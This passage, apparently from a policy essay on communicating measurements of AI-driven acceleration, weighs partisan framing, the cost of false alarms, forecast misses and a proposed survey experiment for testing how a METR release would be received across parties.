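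A third group would accept that an important issue will divide the parties. Acceleration could affect jobs, military power and the value of some of the world's largest companies, and parties exist to contest such issues. Conflict gets an issue onto the agenda, and one committed party may achieve more than two mildly interested ones. But if one party passes a law alone, the other can repeal it after taking power. Worse, if people come to disagree along party lines about whether AI is accelerating, stronger evidence later will persuade only half the country, perhaps when there is little time left.

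These positions are less opposed than they sound, because measurements can be published routinely even while people fight over policy. Americans argue about interest rates and taxes, but the government still publishes unemployment figures on a fixed schedule in much the same format. An evaluator could do the same with measurements of AI acceleration and leave coalition-building and policy fights to other organizations. The weakness is that politicians also attack official statistics when the numbers are politically damaging.

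### The cost of a false alarm

A false alarm makes the next warning less believable. Suppose people think a messenger would announce acceleration 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. The announcement is then 8 times as likely if acceleration is real, so someone who thought there was a 30% chance of it should now think there is about a 77% chance. After one false alarm, that person may raise their estimate of the messenger's false alarm rate from 10% to 40%. The next announcement would then be only twice as likely if acceleration is real, and would raise a 30% chance to about 46%.

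The loss may also be greater in one party. If only Republicans become more suspicious, the next warning will leave Democrats at 77% and Republicans at 46%, so a single mistake would have created a 31-point partisan gap where there was none.

Frequent reports raise the chance of a false alarm. If each quarterly report has a 5% chance of one, and the errors are independent, there is a 46% chance of at least one in three years. Waiting for two positive reports in a row would avoid most false alarms, but at the current pace time horizons would grow by nearly 80% during the extra three months.

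Silence can be a mistake too, and recent forecasting errors have mostly been underestimates. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the best time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and by March it already felt much too low. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a METR researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If missing a real acceleration is four times as bad as a false alarm, it's worth warning people once the chance of acceleration passes 20%. The warning should state the probability, because people can more easily forgive a forecaster who gave a one-in-five chance of something that didn't happen than one who said it was certain.

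### An experiment to test the release

A trial could test several of these choices at once. It would need about 16,700 American adults, half of them Democrats and half Republicans. Some 4,200 would read nothing about acceleration. The other 12,500 would read a short release, clearly labeled as a possible future result so that nobody is deceived, with three features varied at random:

| Feature | Half read | Half read |
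|---|---|---|
| Strength of the evidence | Progress has doubled in speed, mostly because of AI | No clear change in speed |
| Policy | None | A call to pause AI development |
| Who vouches for it | METR | METR and a well-known skeptic |

Everyone would then rate from 0 to 100 how likely it is that AI is speeding up its own development. They would also rate their trust in METR and their support for several policies, so the researchers could separate disagreement about whether the speedup is happening from disagreement about what to do about it.

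The partisan gap in the first rating is the main outcome. Because each comparison uses all 12,500 readers, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a change in the gap of 0.1 standard deviations, or about 3 points if answers have a standard deviation of 30. The group that reads nothing is large enough for the trial to detect a change of the same size caused by the release as a whole. Testing three features makes a false positive more likely, so the researchers should name one comparison in advance as the most important. The policy comparison would be a sensible choice, since remedies have the best record of changing a gap in belief.

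Varying the strength of the evidence tests whether Democrats and Republicans respond to it in the same way, which persuasion studies usually miss. Both should give higher ratings after the strong result than after the weak one. If the difference is 15 points for Democrats and 5 for Republicans, they are responding to the evidence differently, even if their average ratings are close.

A week later, the researchers would contact the readers again and show a random half of them an accusation that METR is biased. If 70% of the readers responded, the trial could detect a change in the gap of about 0.12 standard deviations. This would show whether a first attack on the release changes the gap, but no survey can reproduce the effect of a president joining the attack.
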